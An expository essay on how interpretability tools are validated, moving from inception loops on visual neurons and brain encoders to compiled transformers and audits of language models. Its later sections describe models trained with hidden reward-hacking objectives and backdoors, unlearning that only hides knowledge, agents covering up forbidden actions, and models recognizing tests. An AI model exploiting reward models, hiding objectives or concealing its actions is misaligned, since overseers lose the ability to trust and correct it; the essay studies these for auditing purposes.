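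Researchers could run the check in the twin before using any recording time, but the result can't replace a test in the animal. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* finds that accurate predictions don't fully determine what a twin's hidden layers represent. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) compares a large model of mouse visual cortex with recordings and calls it a "partial digital twin" because it processes stimuli differently from the mouse. The neuron may still respond to an MEI that fails the check in the twin, and an MEI that passes may still produce unusual activity in the animal.

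In the animal, recorded areas would take the place of a network's layers. For a target neuron in V4, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Record from many neurons in V1, V2 and V4 whose receptive fields overlap with the target's.
2. Show the target's MEI, several photographs that excite the target strongly, and several that barely excite it. Match them in size, position and contrast, and repeat each one.
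3. For each area, list the average response of every recorded neuron to each image, leaving out the target.
4. Correlate these lists between images, and compute the score s as for the artificial network.

The experiment uses photographs that strongly excite the neuron instead of photographs from the same category, because V4 neurons don't represent categories. With 20 target neurons, 11 images for each neuron and 20 repeats of each image, it needs 4,400 presentations, which would take a little over an hour at the pace of the mouse experiments.

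Noise complicates the score. If q is the reliability of the average responses to an image (their correlation with a second set of averages), the observed correlation between images a and b is roughly:

ρ_observed = ρ_true · √(q_a q_b)

When all the images have the same reliability, the factor cancels out of s. But MEIs may evoke more reliable responses than photographs do. Suppose the reliability is 0.8 for the MEI and 0.5 for the photographs, and the true correlations are 0.6 for the MEI, 0.6 between strongly exciting photographs and 0.2 for the baseline. The true score is 1, but the observed score would be 1.4. Unless the researchers correct for reliability, noise could make an MEI that fails the check appear to pass.

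A low score would also need a control, because any synthesized image might produce unusual activity in V1. The researchers should therefore also show MEIs of other neurons and images from the LN model. They would still record only a small fraction of the neurons in each area, without knowing which of them send signals to the target neuron, whereas in an artificial network the check covers every unit between the image and the target.

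Some of the necessary data already exist. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024) presents responses to 8,233 photographs in more than 300 categories, recorded from 640 electrodes in seven monkeys, from V2 to the front of the inferotemporal cortex. These recordings could supply the baselines for photographs of the same and different categories, but not the responses to MEIs. Mouse experiments that showed MEIs and photographs in one session could support a version of the check within V1, but not at earlier stages.

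No published study appears to have run the full check on recorded neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) does report a test of a model's predictions for a whole population. The researchers altered photographs to push the activity of recording sites in the inferotemporal cortex in 11 chosen directions, which together spelled out the MIT logo, and the recordings showed a clearly recognizable version of it. This is stronger evidence about the population than one neuron's response would be. But altered photographs are less likely than images synthesized from noise to activate the earlier areas in an unusual way.

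Brain scans can cover all the visual areas at once. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) synthesized images to change activity in the human amygdala, which is outside the visual cortex, and measured changes consistent with its predictions in new participants. Such scans would let researchers compare responses to synthesized images and photographs in every area on the way to the target. However, each voxel averages over a very large number of neurons, so two images could activate different neurons in V1 and still produce the same scan.

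## What a successful test on real neurons establishes

In an inception loop, it is easy to confuse the neuron, the model fitted to it, and the explanation a person draws from the image. A strong response to an MEI is evidence about all three, but it is stronger evidence about some than about others.

The experiment synthesizes the image for which the model predicts the neuron's largest response, then compares that prediction with the neuron's actual average response. If they agree, the model was right about that image. An explanation such as "this neuron detects a curved edge beside a fine texture" implies predictions about many images, including ones with the edge but no texture and ones with the texture but no edge. The response to the synthesized image tests only one of these predictions.

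Walker and Sinz call the finding that MEIs excited neurons more than the best photographs did "another strong test for our model".

In an artificial network, researchers run gradient ascent on the unit itself, so n and m are the same function, and n(x*) equals m(x*) whatever the picture looks like. The comparison that takes neuroscientists days of recording is therefore unnecessary. The step from the picture to the explanation still needs testing, and the inception loop doesn't test it for neurons either. The experiments that asked people to predict how artificial units respond did test it, and synthesized pictures helped people no more than photographs did.

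### Two cells with the same best and worst images

A small example shows how a model can pass the test while the explanation is wrong. Suppose an image contains a curved edge of strength a and a fine texture of strength b, each between 0 and 1. Two cells respond as follows:

Cell one: r₁ = 0.9ab + 0.1 max(a, b)

Cell two: r₂ = 0.1ab + 0.9 max(a, b)

Cell one responds strongly only when both features are strong, because its response is the product ab. Cell two's response is max(a, b), so one strong feature is enough.

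Both cells reach their maximum of 1 only at (1, 1) and are silent only at (0, 0), so they have the same MEI and the same LEI. A person who sees the edge and the texture together in the MEI might conclude that the cell detects the combination, which describes cell one well but not cell two. Showing the animal the same two images more times would not reveal the mistake.

Other images do reveal it. The table adds a third cell, with r₃ = 0.9a + 0.1b, which responds mainly to the edge and again has the same MEI and LEI:

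| Image | (a, b) | Cell one | Cell two | Cell three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and texture | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge alone | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Texture alone | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both at half strength | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.5 |

An image with only the edge separates cell one from the other two, and an image with only the texture separates cell two from cell three, so researchers need both images to tell all three cells apart. In a real experiment they would also have to keep the contrast constant, for example by replacing the missing feature with a pattern that doesn't affect the cell.

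Fading the whole MEI is a much weaker test than removing one feature. The responses of cells one and two differ by 0.8(max(a, b) − ab), where a and b are the strengths of the two features. The difference is 0.8 when one feature is at full strength and the other is absent, but at most 0.2 when both have the same strength. With noisy responses, the number of repeats needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the faded image would need at least 16 times as many repeats as the image with one feature removed.

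The model can be wrong in the same way. If the edge and the texture nearly always appear together, at similar strengths, in the training photographs, cells one and two will respond to those photographs almost identically, so a twin of cell two could learn the formula for cell one. The twin's MEI would be correct, and cell two would respond to it exactly as predicted. But the twin would predict a response of 0.1 to the edge alone, when the cell's actual response would be 0.9.

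Neither cell ever responds less when a feature gets stronger, so the impossibility theorem of Geirhos and colleagues applies here. An accurate twin avoids the problem because it separately predicts the response to the edge alone. Researchers can look up that prediction before using any recording time, if they think to do so.

### The best case for the loop

Showing synthesized images back to the animal is still a demanding test of the model, because deep networks often fail on images unlike those they trained on. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) examines this weakness in models of brain-scan responses built on 14 image networks. Image changes too small for people to notice could greatly shift the predicted response. The shifts were smaller in models built on networks with adversarial training (training on images altered to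 fool the network).

An experiment on monkeys shows that testing synthesized images on real neurons can reveal a difference between models that doesn't show up in ordinary scores. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face-selective areas of the inferotemporal cortex while a macaque looked at photographs. They fitted two models to the responses, one using features from a standard ResNet-50 and the other from an adversarially trained version. At many recording sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.

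The group then chose ten photographs and the five most reliable sites. Using feature accentuation with each model, they made 11 versions of each photograph, intended to move the response in even steps from below its original level to above it. The monkey saw the images the next day. The correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 for the adversarially trained model and 0.47 for the standard model. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31.

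Prince and colleagues also synthesized images for which one model predicted a strong response and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. Photographs altered using that model emphasized the outlines of faces, while those altered using the standard model emphasized textures such as hair and fur. A researcher with only the scores on photographs could have picked either model, and the choice would have changed their conclusion about the neurons.

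These results come from a handful of sites, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Binxu Wang (2025), in the conference abstract *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, similarly compared ten image networks in five macaques, recording from V3, V4 or the front of the inferotemporal cortex. All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to photographs about equally well, yet their synthesized images differed substantially. Only images from the adversarially trained networks consistently changed the neurons' responses as intended. The experiment that spelled out the MIT logo in neural activity also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, fitted to responses to at least 10,000 photographs.

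A loop can also overturn an accepted account of what neurons respond to, as the 2019 experiment did for Gabor patches in mouse V1. For this, the MEI only has to excite the neuron reliably more than the best Gabor does, even if another image would excite it more still. The comparison therefore depends on a fair choice of Gabor. Walker and Sinz used the twin to choose each one, so an error in the twin could have left a better Gabor untested. That is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, but showing several Gabors per neuron would have settled the question.

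Rejecting an account takes much less evidence than establishing one. The mouse data can show that the Gabor account is wrong for these neurons without showing what the right account is.

Finally, the loop can rank methods of producing images by the responses they evoke. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, evolved images for the same recording sites with two generative networks at once. The generator from the 2019 evolution experiments, called DeePSim, mostly produces textures. The other, BigGAN, produces realistic objects. A search succeeded if the neurons' activity rose significantly:

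| Area | Searches with each generator | Successful with textures | Successful with objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 106 | 67 | 65 |

The best method therefore depends on the brain area, and the ranking may not carry over to artificial networks. When Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on units of image classifiers, the texture generator produced higher activations in every layer they tested, including the last, where units stand for objects. Researchers relying on the results from inferotemporal cortex would have expected the generators to tie.

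A ranking by response also doesn't measure how well people understand the images. Zhou and colleagues show that three synthesis methods produced drastically different pictures for the same unit of an artificial network. Comparing activations would show which picture excites the unit most, but not which one would lead a person to the right description.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that researchers test only the neurons that suit the method. The 2019 group chose reliable, well-predicted neurons, and the V4 studies left out about half of those recorded. A reviewer of Franke's 2026 study of dual-feature selectivity said that this selection cast doubt on its V4 results. Franke's group replied that V4 neurons are more complex and that the model lacked relevant information, such as the image's surroundings and the preceding images. They argued that analyzing only well-predicted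 neurons protects the conclusions from these gaps.

The reply is sound if the claim is only that neurons of a certain kind exist. It doesn't show how often a tool misleads, because that requires a sample that wasn't selected for predictability. An auditor of an AI system can't restrict the audit to convenient units. The excluded neurons are also hard to interpret as evidence about AI tools, because researchers excluded them for being badly predicted by the twin, and artificial units don't need a twin.

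If researchers show a neuron only images that should excite it, an explanation that is far too broad can pass the test. The mouse experiment partly addresses this problem, because researchers also showed each neuron the MEIs of 149 others, and it responded weakly to most of them. Prince and colleagues go further by testing intermediate and lowered responses. But these controls test the model's predictions, and an explanation of the neuron would need separate controls.

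Oikarinen and colleagues check whether a test can detect a wrong explanation. They start with a correct description and randomly remove half of the examples that fit it, which makes it too narrow, then see whether its score falls. They also do the reverse, adding examples to make the description too broad. Researchers could apply the same checks to an inception loop. If the score stays the same when "edge and texture" becomes "edge or texture", the experiment can't distinguish a cell that needs both features from one that responds to either.

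The objection about shared priors is that the twin's features, the image generator and the test photographs often all derive from ImageNet, so they could agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Measuring the neuron's response answers part of this objection. The neuron was not trained on ImageNet, so if it responds strongly to an image, shared biases in the software can't have produced that response. But those biases can still determine which of many equally exciting images a person sees.

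For one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, and the object generator produced something like a bird standing on grass. The site's responses to the two images did not differ significantly. A person who saw only the bird might have concluded that the neurons detect birds. Seeing both images makes it easier to notice that the curve of the bird's neck resembles the curved surface.

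The two generators' images for the same site overlapped, but only slightly. Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of each image best predicted the response, then correlated the maps from the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 for the same site and about zero for different sites. Both generators were trained on ImageNet, so their priors differ less than they could. Lad and colleagues suggest a stricter comparison for their own method, using scientific or artistic images and twins whose features come from a different image collection.

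The last objection is that nobody knows the mechanism in cortex, so a mechanistic explanation can't be checked against it. This doesn't matter for claims about what excites a neuron, but there is no good reply for claims about how the neuron computes its response, and the twin can't supply the missing mechanism.

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* compares eight twins of mouse V1 that differ only in the part that processes the image. Two of them predicted neural responses almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But a simple classifier could decode a grating's orientation from one twin's hidden activity with 78% accuracy, and from the other's with only 61%. Researchers who found a mechanism in one of these twins would have little reason, based on its prediction score, to prefer that mechanism to the other twin's.

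Testing a mechanism requires intervening inside the brain, and Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment. Neurons in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex are active while it prepares a movement. Each half might sustain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. The results support an account in which either half can sustain the activity and restore it in the other. Neither recordings of normal activity nor an image that strongly excites the neurons could have distinguished between these possibilities.

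Even such interventions can mislead. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect comes partly from disrupting other circuits.

### A checklist for claims of validation

When a paper says that real neurons validated its tool, four questions help to establish what the experiment tested:

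1. What did the researchers predict in advance? They should have fixed the model, the images and the measure of success before they recorded the responses. If the claim is about an explanation, the explanation should make a prediction of its own.
2. Which rival did the tool beat? Random images are an easy rival, and the best of thousands of photographs is a harder one. For an explanation, the rival should be another explanation that fits the same MEI.
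3. What did the animal see? "Closed loop" and "verification" can refer to a test on the twin alone, as both terms do in the paper by Lad and colleagues.
4. What result would have counted as failure, and whose failure would it have been?

Three of the experiments give quite different answers:

| | Walker and Sinz | Prince and colleagues | Lad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Each neuron responds more to its MEI than to the controls | Responses follow 11 intended levels | Pictures made from a description get extreme responses |
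| Rival | Linear filters, Gabors and photographs | A model with a similar score on photographs | Random photographs |
| Shown to the animal | MEIs and all the controls | Altered photographs from both models | None of the generated pictures |
| Failure | Neurons prefer the controls, or have no preference | Responses don't follow the intended levels | Predicted responses stay in the ordinary range |
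| What success supports | The twin's predictions for the selected neurons | One model over the other, near the chosen photographs | The description, as an account of the twin |

Asking what a failed test would have shown matters most for the claim that neurons validate feature visualization. If the mouse neurons had responded weakly to their MEIs, researchers would probably have blamed the twin for making bad predictions on unfamiliar images, and hardly anyone would have concluded that activation maximization misrepresents the units of artificial networks. So a strong response is not much evidence that it represents them correctly.

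## Other tests with known answers, and the step to language models

A test can count against an interpretability tool only if researchers trust the known answer more than they trust the tool. They have no such answer for most neurons in V4. Some regions of the human brain are better test cases, because neuroscientists established what these regions respond to before anyone synthesized images for them. Researchers can also test tools on machines that people designed, or on AI models in which they have planted something for the tool to find.

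### Brain regions with an established preference

Earlier experiments had established the preferences of MT and the fusiform face area (FFA), and shown that the parahippocampal place area (PPA) responds to scenes and buildings. These findings don't depend on activation maximization, so they can be used to check its results.

Bladon and Bent used them this way in May 2026, in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*. TRIBE v2 is a brain encoder from Meta, a model that predicts fMRI responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex. It takes its input from V-JEPA 2, a 40-layer network trained on video, so the gradient has to pass back through both networks to reach the image. Bladon and Bent repeated one still image to fill a 64-frame clip and adjusted it for 3,000 steps to raise this quantity:

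J = r̂_target − r̂_rest − λ‖S‖²

Here r̂_target is the average predicted response in the target region, r̂_rest is the average over the rest of the cortex, and S is the list of the image's frequency components. The last term mildly penalizes fine texture. Without the second term, the images tended to raise the predicted response in many regions at once, because TRIBE v2's predictions for neighboring regions rise and fall together. The method used no image generator, so if a face appeared in an image, it could not be due to a generator's bias toward faces.

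They made five grayscale images for each of seven regions. The responses below are predictions, in standard deviations of the scanner signal, for the run with the highest value of each target:

| Target | Expected | What the images showed | Response in target | Highest response in another region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small oriented edges | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.155 | 0.123 (V2) |
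| V2 | Contours, textures | Much the same, with more junctions | 0.138 | 0.158 (V1) |
| V3 | Contours, textures | Larger patterns | 0.179 | 0.251 (V4) |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes, color | Curves two to three times the scale of V1's | 0.292 | 0.144 (FFA) |
| MT | Motion | Streaks | 0.490 | 0.152 (FFA) |
| FFA | Faces | Eyes, noses, mouths | 0.339 | 0.189 (MT) |
| PPA | Scenes, buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 | 0.132 (V4) |

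The images for MT and the FFA were as expected, and the patterns grew larger from V1 to V4. However, the encoder predicts that the images for V3 will excite V4 more than V3. The paper treats this as the only exception, but by its own numbers V2 has the same problem. V4's known preference for color could not appear because the images were grayscale.

The PPA images are the most instructive failure. Bladon and Bent say the lines do not obviously look like scenes, and they decline to interpret them further. The encoder could be wrong about the PPA, the optimization could have found an unrepresentative image, or "scenes" could be too coarse a description of what the PPA responds to. In 2014, Shahin Nasr and colleagues reported that scene-selective regions respond more to shapes with straight edges and right angles than to rounded ones, so the lines may be part of what the PPA responds to. We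 can't tell from the images alone which explanation is right.

For the FFA, the clearest face came from a different run than the image with the highest predicted response. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five original FFA images in their figure with this face, and they recommend choosing representative images by eye instead of by activation. That makes sense for an illustration, but it weakens the test, because someone who expects a face will choose the image that looks most like one. A stricter test would be to shuffle all 35 images and ask people who don't know the targets to sort them by region. They would get about five right by guessing.

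The optimized face had a predicted response of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face and 0.039 for a drawing. This comparison is rough because it uses only one photograph and one drawing. A color version scored 0.343, but part of that came from fine texture laid over the face. A high predicted response is therefore a poor guide to whether an image looks like what the region normally responds to. Nobody showed the images to people, so the study tests the encoder and the method together without measuring the brain's response to the images.

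### Showing the images to people in a scanner

In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) scanned people who were looking at the synthesized images. Their encoding model took about 78,000 features per movie frame from 21 layers of Inception V3, an image classifier. It predicted each voxel's response as a weighted sum of those features, with the weights fitted to two hours of movie clips.

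The study covered V3, the FFA, the object-selective area LO, the extrastriate body area (EBA) and the retrosplenial complex (RSC), which responds to scenes. Many regions respond to some of the same things, such as high contrast. To bring out what is particular to a region, the researchers standardized its weights, subtracted the average weights of all five regions, and ran activation maximization on the difference for 2,500 steps.

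In each of two participants, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to the images for the other regions. The difference was significant in the EBA, the FFA and the RSC in one participant, but only in the FFA in the other. The researchers then built images from the average of four people's models and showed them to four other people. V3, the EBA and the FFA responded significantly more to their own images. The RSC also responded more to its own images, but not significantly, and LO did not respond more to its own.

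These are measured responses, so they support the encoding model more directly than the TRIBE v2 images do. The comparison was fairly easy, though, because it set the FFA's images against images made for other regions rather than photographs of faces, which might have excited the FFA more. Each significance test also used only 20 measurements, so the method could have worked in some cases where the result was not significant.

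Shinkle and Lescroart also computed images for single voxels outside the five regions. The images looked like scenes in one patch of the parietal lobe, where another group had recently reported a scene-selective area. In a patch behind the PPA, they looked like upright bodies. No earlier study had reported that preference, and the researchers say it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

### Videos and unmapped regions

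A still image can show only signs of motion, such as streaks. Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, synthesized two-second videos instead. Computing gradients through a video generator is expensive and, in their tests, unreliable. When they applied an existing gradient-based method to video, its results had lower predicted responses than the average natural clip. They therefore evolved text prompts:

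1. Build each prompt from a menu of attributes, such as subject, lighting, camera movement and type of event.
2. Generate a picture from each of 20 prompts, and score it by the encoding model's predicted response in the target region.
3. Keep the best 30%, mix their attributes, change some at random, and repeat for 400 pictures in all.
4. Fix the best picture as the first frame, and search the same way over 200 videos that start from it.

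The winning videos showed faces for the FFA, scenes for the PPA, bodies for the EBA and coherent motion for MT. Compared with the first frame alone, the full videos raised the predicted response by 0.61 in MT and 0.14 in the FFA, in the encoder's arbitrary units. The larger increase in MT fits what neuroscientists know about the two regions.

The menu makes this an easier test than the one with TRIBE v2. If it offers a face as a subject, the search only has to select it, and the generator draws a convincing one. Tang and colleagues also ran a more informative experiment, in which they fixed the first frame as two stacked plasticine discs and optimized only the movement. The videos optimized for the posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region linked to social perception, introduced facelike features and coordinated interaction. Those for MT mostly showed objects moving and oscillating. All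 of these responses are predictions, and the group leaves scanning people to future work.

Researchers mainly want such methods for uncharacterized regions. Adeli, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain*, divided the brain into 1,000 regions, used an encoding model to find or synthesize the most exciting images for each, and computed a label for the region from those images. They confirmed that the method gave the right answer for known face, place and word areas, then applied it to regions with no established preference. Some of these seemed to respond to complex combinations, including tool use.

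Testing known regions first is sensible, but they are probably easier than the rest. Neuroscientists discovered the FFA early partly because one word describes its preference well. A method can get "faces" right and still mislead about a region whose preference takes a paragraph to describe. Even for the FFA, an image with an eye and a mouth would pass the test regardless of what else it contained. Tests on known regions can expose a method that fails badly, but they can't show whether the details of its images mean anything.

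### A chip and a compiled program

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, down to each of its 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors.

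One method was to disable transistors individually and see which games still ran. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were each needed for only one or two of the games. These transistors take part in simple operations such as adding binary digits, which the games happen to use differently, but a neuroscientist might conclude that those needed only for Donkey Kong were specific to that game. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although no transistor's function is to represent brightness.

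Every measurement in the study was correct, since removing one of those transistors does stop one game. The mistake would be in the explanation. Because the chip's design is public, nobody could blame the failure on noise or a bad model. But engineers designed the chip rather than training it, so a method that fails there could still work on a neural network.

*Tracr* (2023) brings the known mechanism closer to current AI. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. For example, a program could compute, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are x:

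1. Mark each x with 1 and every other letter with 0.
2. At each position, average the marks up to that point.

For the text "x a c x", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, a feedforward layer, which works on each position separately, marks each "x". An attention head, which combines information from different positions, then averages the marks up to each position. A tool's result is wrong if it shows the feedforward layer comparing positions, and the person who wrote the program knows this before running the tool.

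Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to recover the program from the weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced did the same thing as the original. So roughly 40% behaved correctly but did not match the original code. Some of those differences may be harmless, such as two independent steps in a different order. Still, the network would score more than twice as high on a test of behavior alone as on one that required the exact program.

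The decompiler learned from a large set of compiled networks, and the paper describing it attributes its success to the simple form of those networks' weights. Networks that learn from data don't have such tidy weights, and *Tracr* acknowledges that anyone is unlikely to compile a full language model. Compiled programs are therefore an easy test, and a tool that fails it has a serious problem.

Handwritten weights can also test an explanation of a trained network. Mineault and colleagues describe an example involving curve detectors in an image classifier. Researchers used synthesized images and photographs to find units that seemed to respond to curves, then measured how the units' activity changed with the angle and curvature of a line. Next, they wrote the weights of a circuit by hand, following their explanation, and the circuit reproduced the main findings. This is strong evidence for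 the explanation, although different weights could produce the same behavior.

### Language models with a planted objective

Researchers can't set the weights of a realistically sized AI system by hand, but they can control part of its training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents about reward models, the networks developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. The documents described errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the language model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that they had described but never rewarded, which suggests a general tendency to do whatever reward models score highly.

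Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the group had done. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the training data and did not find it. The successful teams could have come across the documents about reward models just by searching the training data, so their success doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

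Later work better isolates how much a tool contributes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an internal activation, a long list of numbers, into text, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers then gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

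The training doesn't directly reward text that people understand correctly. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, using phrases that let them reconstruct the numbers well but mean something else to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. The audit benchmark also provides some protection, since a misleading passage would usually send an agent in the wrong direction.

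Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used several models with planted faults, including backdoors (behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger). They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the hidden behavior.

Their work also shows that the supposedly known answer in a test can be wrong. They examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Anyone who tested a tool on these models, assuming the knowledge was gone, would have marked the tool wrong for finding it.

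*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a post on automating alignment audits, names validation as one of their two major challenges, along with the amount of human work they require. After auditing an ordinary model, researchers can't be sure they found everything. If they plant the objectives themselves, they can count how many the audit missed. But this count may underestimate what an audit would miss in an ordinary model, because a fault added in a short extra round of training may leave clearer traces than one that develops over the whole of training. Comparing neurons before and after a fault appears also requires an earlier version of the model without the fault.

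| Test | What researchers know | Cost | Similarity to a deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception loop | The measured response of each neuron to each image | Days of recording per animal | Low: noisy cells, studied through a fitted model |
| Known brain regions | An established preference, often a single word | Computing time, plus scanning if people see the images | Low: each voxel averages over many neurons |
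| Microprocessor | The complete mechanism | A simulation | Low: engineers designed every part |
| Compiled transformers | The complete mechanism | Minutes of computing and a short program | Partial: the same kind of parts, but tiny and untrained |
| Planted objective | What the researchers trained the model to do, but not the mechanism | Training a model, then auditors' time | High: a real language model with an artificial fault |

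None of these tests combines a fully known mechanism with a realistic system. For most claims about AI safety, a planted objective is probably the most useful test, because it comes closest to the question an auditor has to answer. Trying tools on compiled programs first takes little effort and can rule out bad ones.

### What is different about a language model

Activation maximization works on images because a pixel's brightness can change in small steps. A language model reads tokens (words or parts of words), and one token can't be changed gradually into another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten. Researchers can optimize the numbers that represent a token inside the model, but the result usually matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose the activation. They can also test many real passages or change words by trial and error,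 much as *NEvo* does with prompts. Both of these approaches find only the best text tried, which may be far from the best possible text.

Many units in language models also respond to several unrelated things. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0% and 35% of units respond to a single concept, depending on the model and the criterion. Suppose a unit's response is max(a, 0.95b), where a is the strength of a cat's face and b is the strength of the front of a car, each between 0 and 1. A car alone can produce 95% of the maximum response, but the image that produces the maximum must contain a cat's face, so a researcher who saw only that image could easily miss the cars.

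This is one reason many researchers turned from single units to directions, which are weighted combinations of many units that sparse autoencoders or other methods learn from the model's activity. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes that this was necessary. He argues that the field misread its main evidence, because Inception-V1, the network behind the best-known examples of mixed units, had architectural problems in its later layers. With ordinary improvements, and without a larger network or more data, he finds 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis.

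Geirhos and Borowski also tested feature visualization on Inception-V1, so their results could be too pessimistic if its later layers are unusually confusing. But none of the nine networks that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested was easier to interpret than Inception-V1. The two findings are hard to reconcile, although they rest on different networks and different tests of interpretability. Shone and Dunlap also argue that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

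Mineault and colleagues' roadmap lists differences between brains and artificial networks, two of which make a language model easier to test. Researchers have complete access to the model, and its activity is free of noise, so they don't need to show it the same input repeatedly or select reliable neurons. Mineault and colleagues also point out that neurons with similar preferences lie close together in the cortex, and without that arrangement there would be no FFA to test. A standard language model isn't arranged this way, so it has no obvious counterpart to a region with a long-established preference.

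Current tools differ from activation maximization, too. The Jacobian lens, for example, reads out the concepts a language model represents partway through its computation. A Jacobian lists how much each output would change if each internal value changed slightly, and the lens averages these lists over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The model responds identically each time it is given the same text, so this noise comes from the variety of the texts.

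AI laboratories have also changed their goals for interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely toward problems it could solve directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026. Anthropic's team now focuses on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

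Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less of it. AI agents have also carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to them. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough as the main defense.

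A picture of what excites one unit helps little in investigating why a model went wrong. An investigator needs to know whether a description of the model's internal activity is true in that particular case.

### What carries over from the loop

The final step of the inception loop, showing the synthesized images to the animal, is unnecessary for an artificial unit, but a similar step becomes relevant when researchers study an approximation of the network rather than the network itself. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activity, and a text description may leave out part of that activity. Both can be accurate on ordinary text and wrong on other inputs, as a digital twin can be wrong about synthesized images. Researchers can check their predictions by testing them on the original network.

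Making predictions in advance carries over completely to language models. Marks's teams did not know the model's objective, so they couldn't adjust their account of the model to fit it. Images in the TRIBE v2 study were chosen by eye, without this protection.

Intervening in a language model is much easier than intervening in a brain. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, the model kept returning to the bridge in conversation, as the feature's description predicted. But strengthening a feature far beyond its normal range tests the description only at an extreme, as showing a neuron its MEI does. Removing components can also mislead, as it did with the chip. Mineault and colleagues note that removing the units involved in an undesirable behavior often fails to stop it, because other parts of the network can do the same job. So a component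 may have been in use even if removing it changes nothing.

The most neglected lesson may be to compare a method with its rivals. Just as Walker and Sinz tested MEIs against Gabors and photographs, Shone and Dunlap tested single neurons against other ways of detecting harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search and a search for similar passages, and they would have looked like the best available tool if the test had left out classifiers trained on labeled examples, which usually did better.

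Suppose a tool describes a pattern of activity in a language model as a sign that the model has recognized a test. Researchers could write new situations that resemble tests without using the word "test", along with ordinary conversations about school exams, and predict which ones will produce the pattern. They could also weaken the pattern and check whether the model then behaves as it does when nothing suggests a test. If the tool's description is right, it should predict the results better than a rival description such as "text about exams". A failure could not be explained by an animal, noise or a fitted twin, as it could in the experiments on neurons. Even if the description predicts well, researchers would have no independent record of what the model had recognized unless they had planted it themselves.
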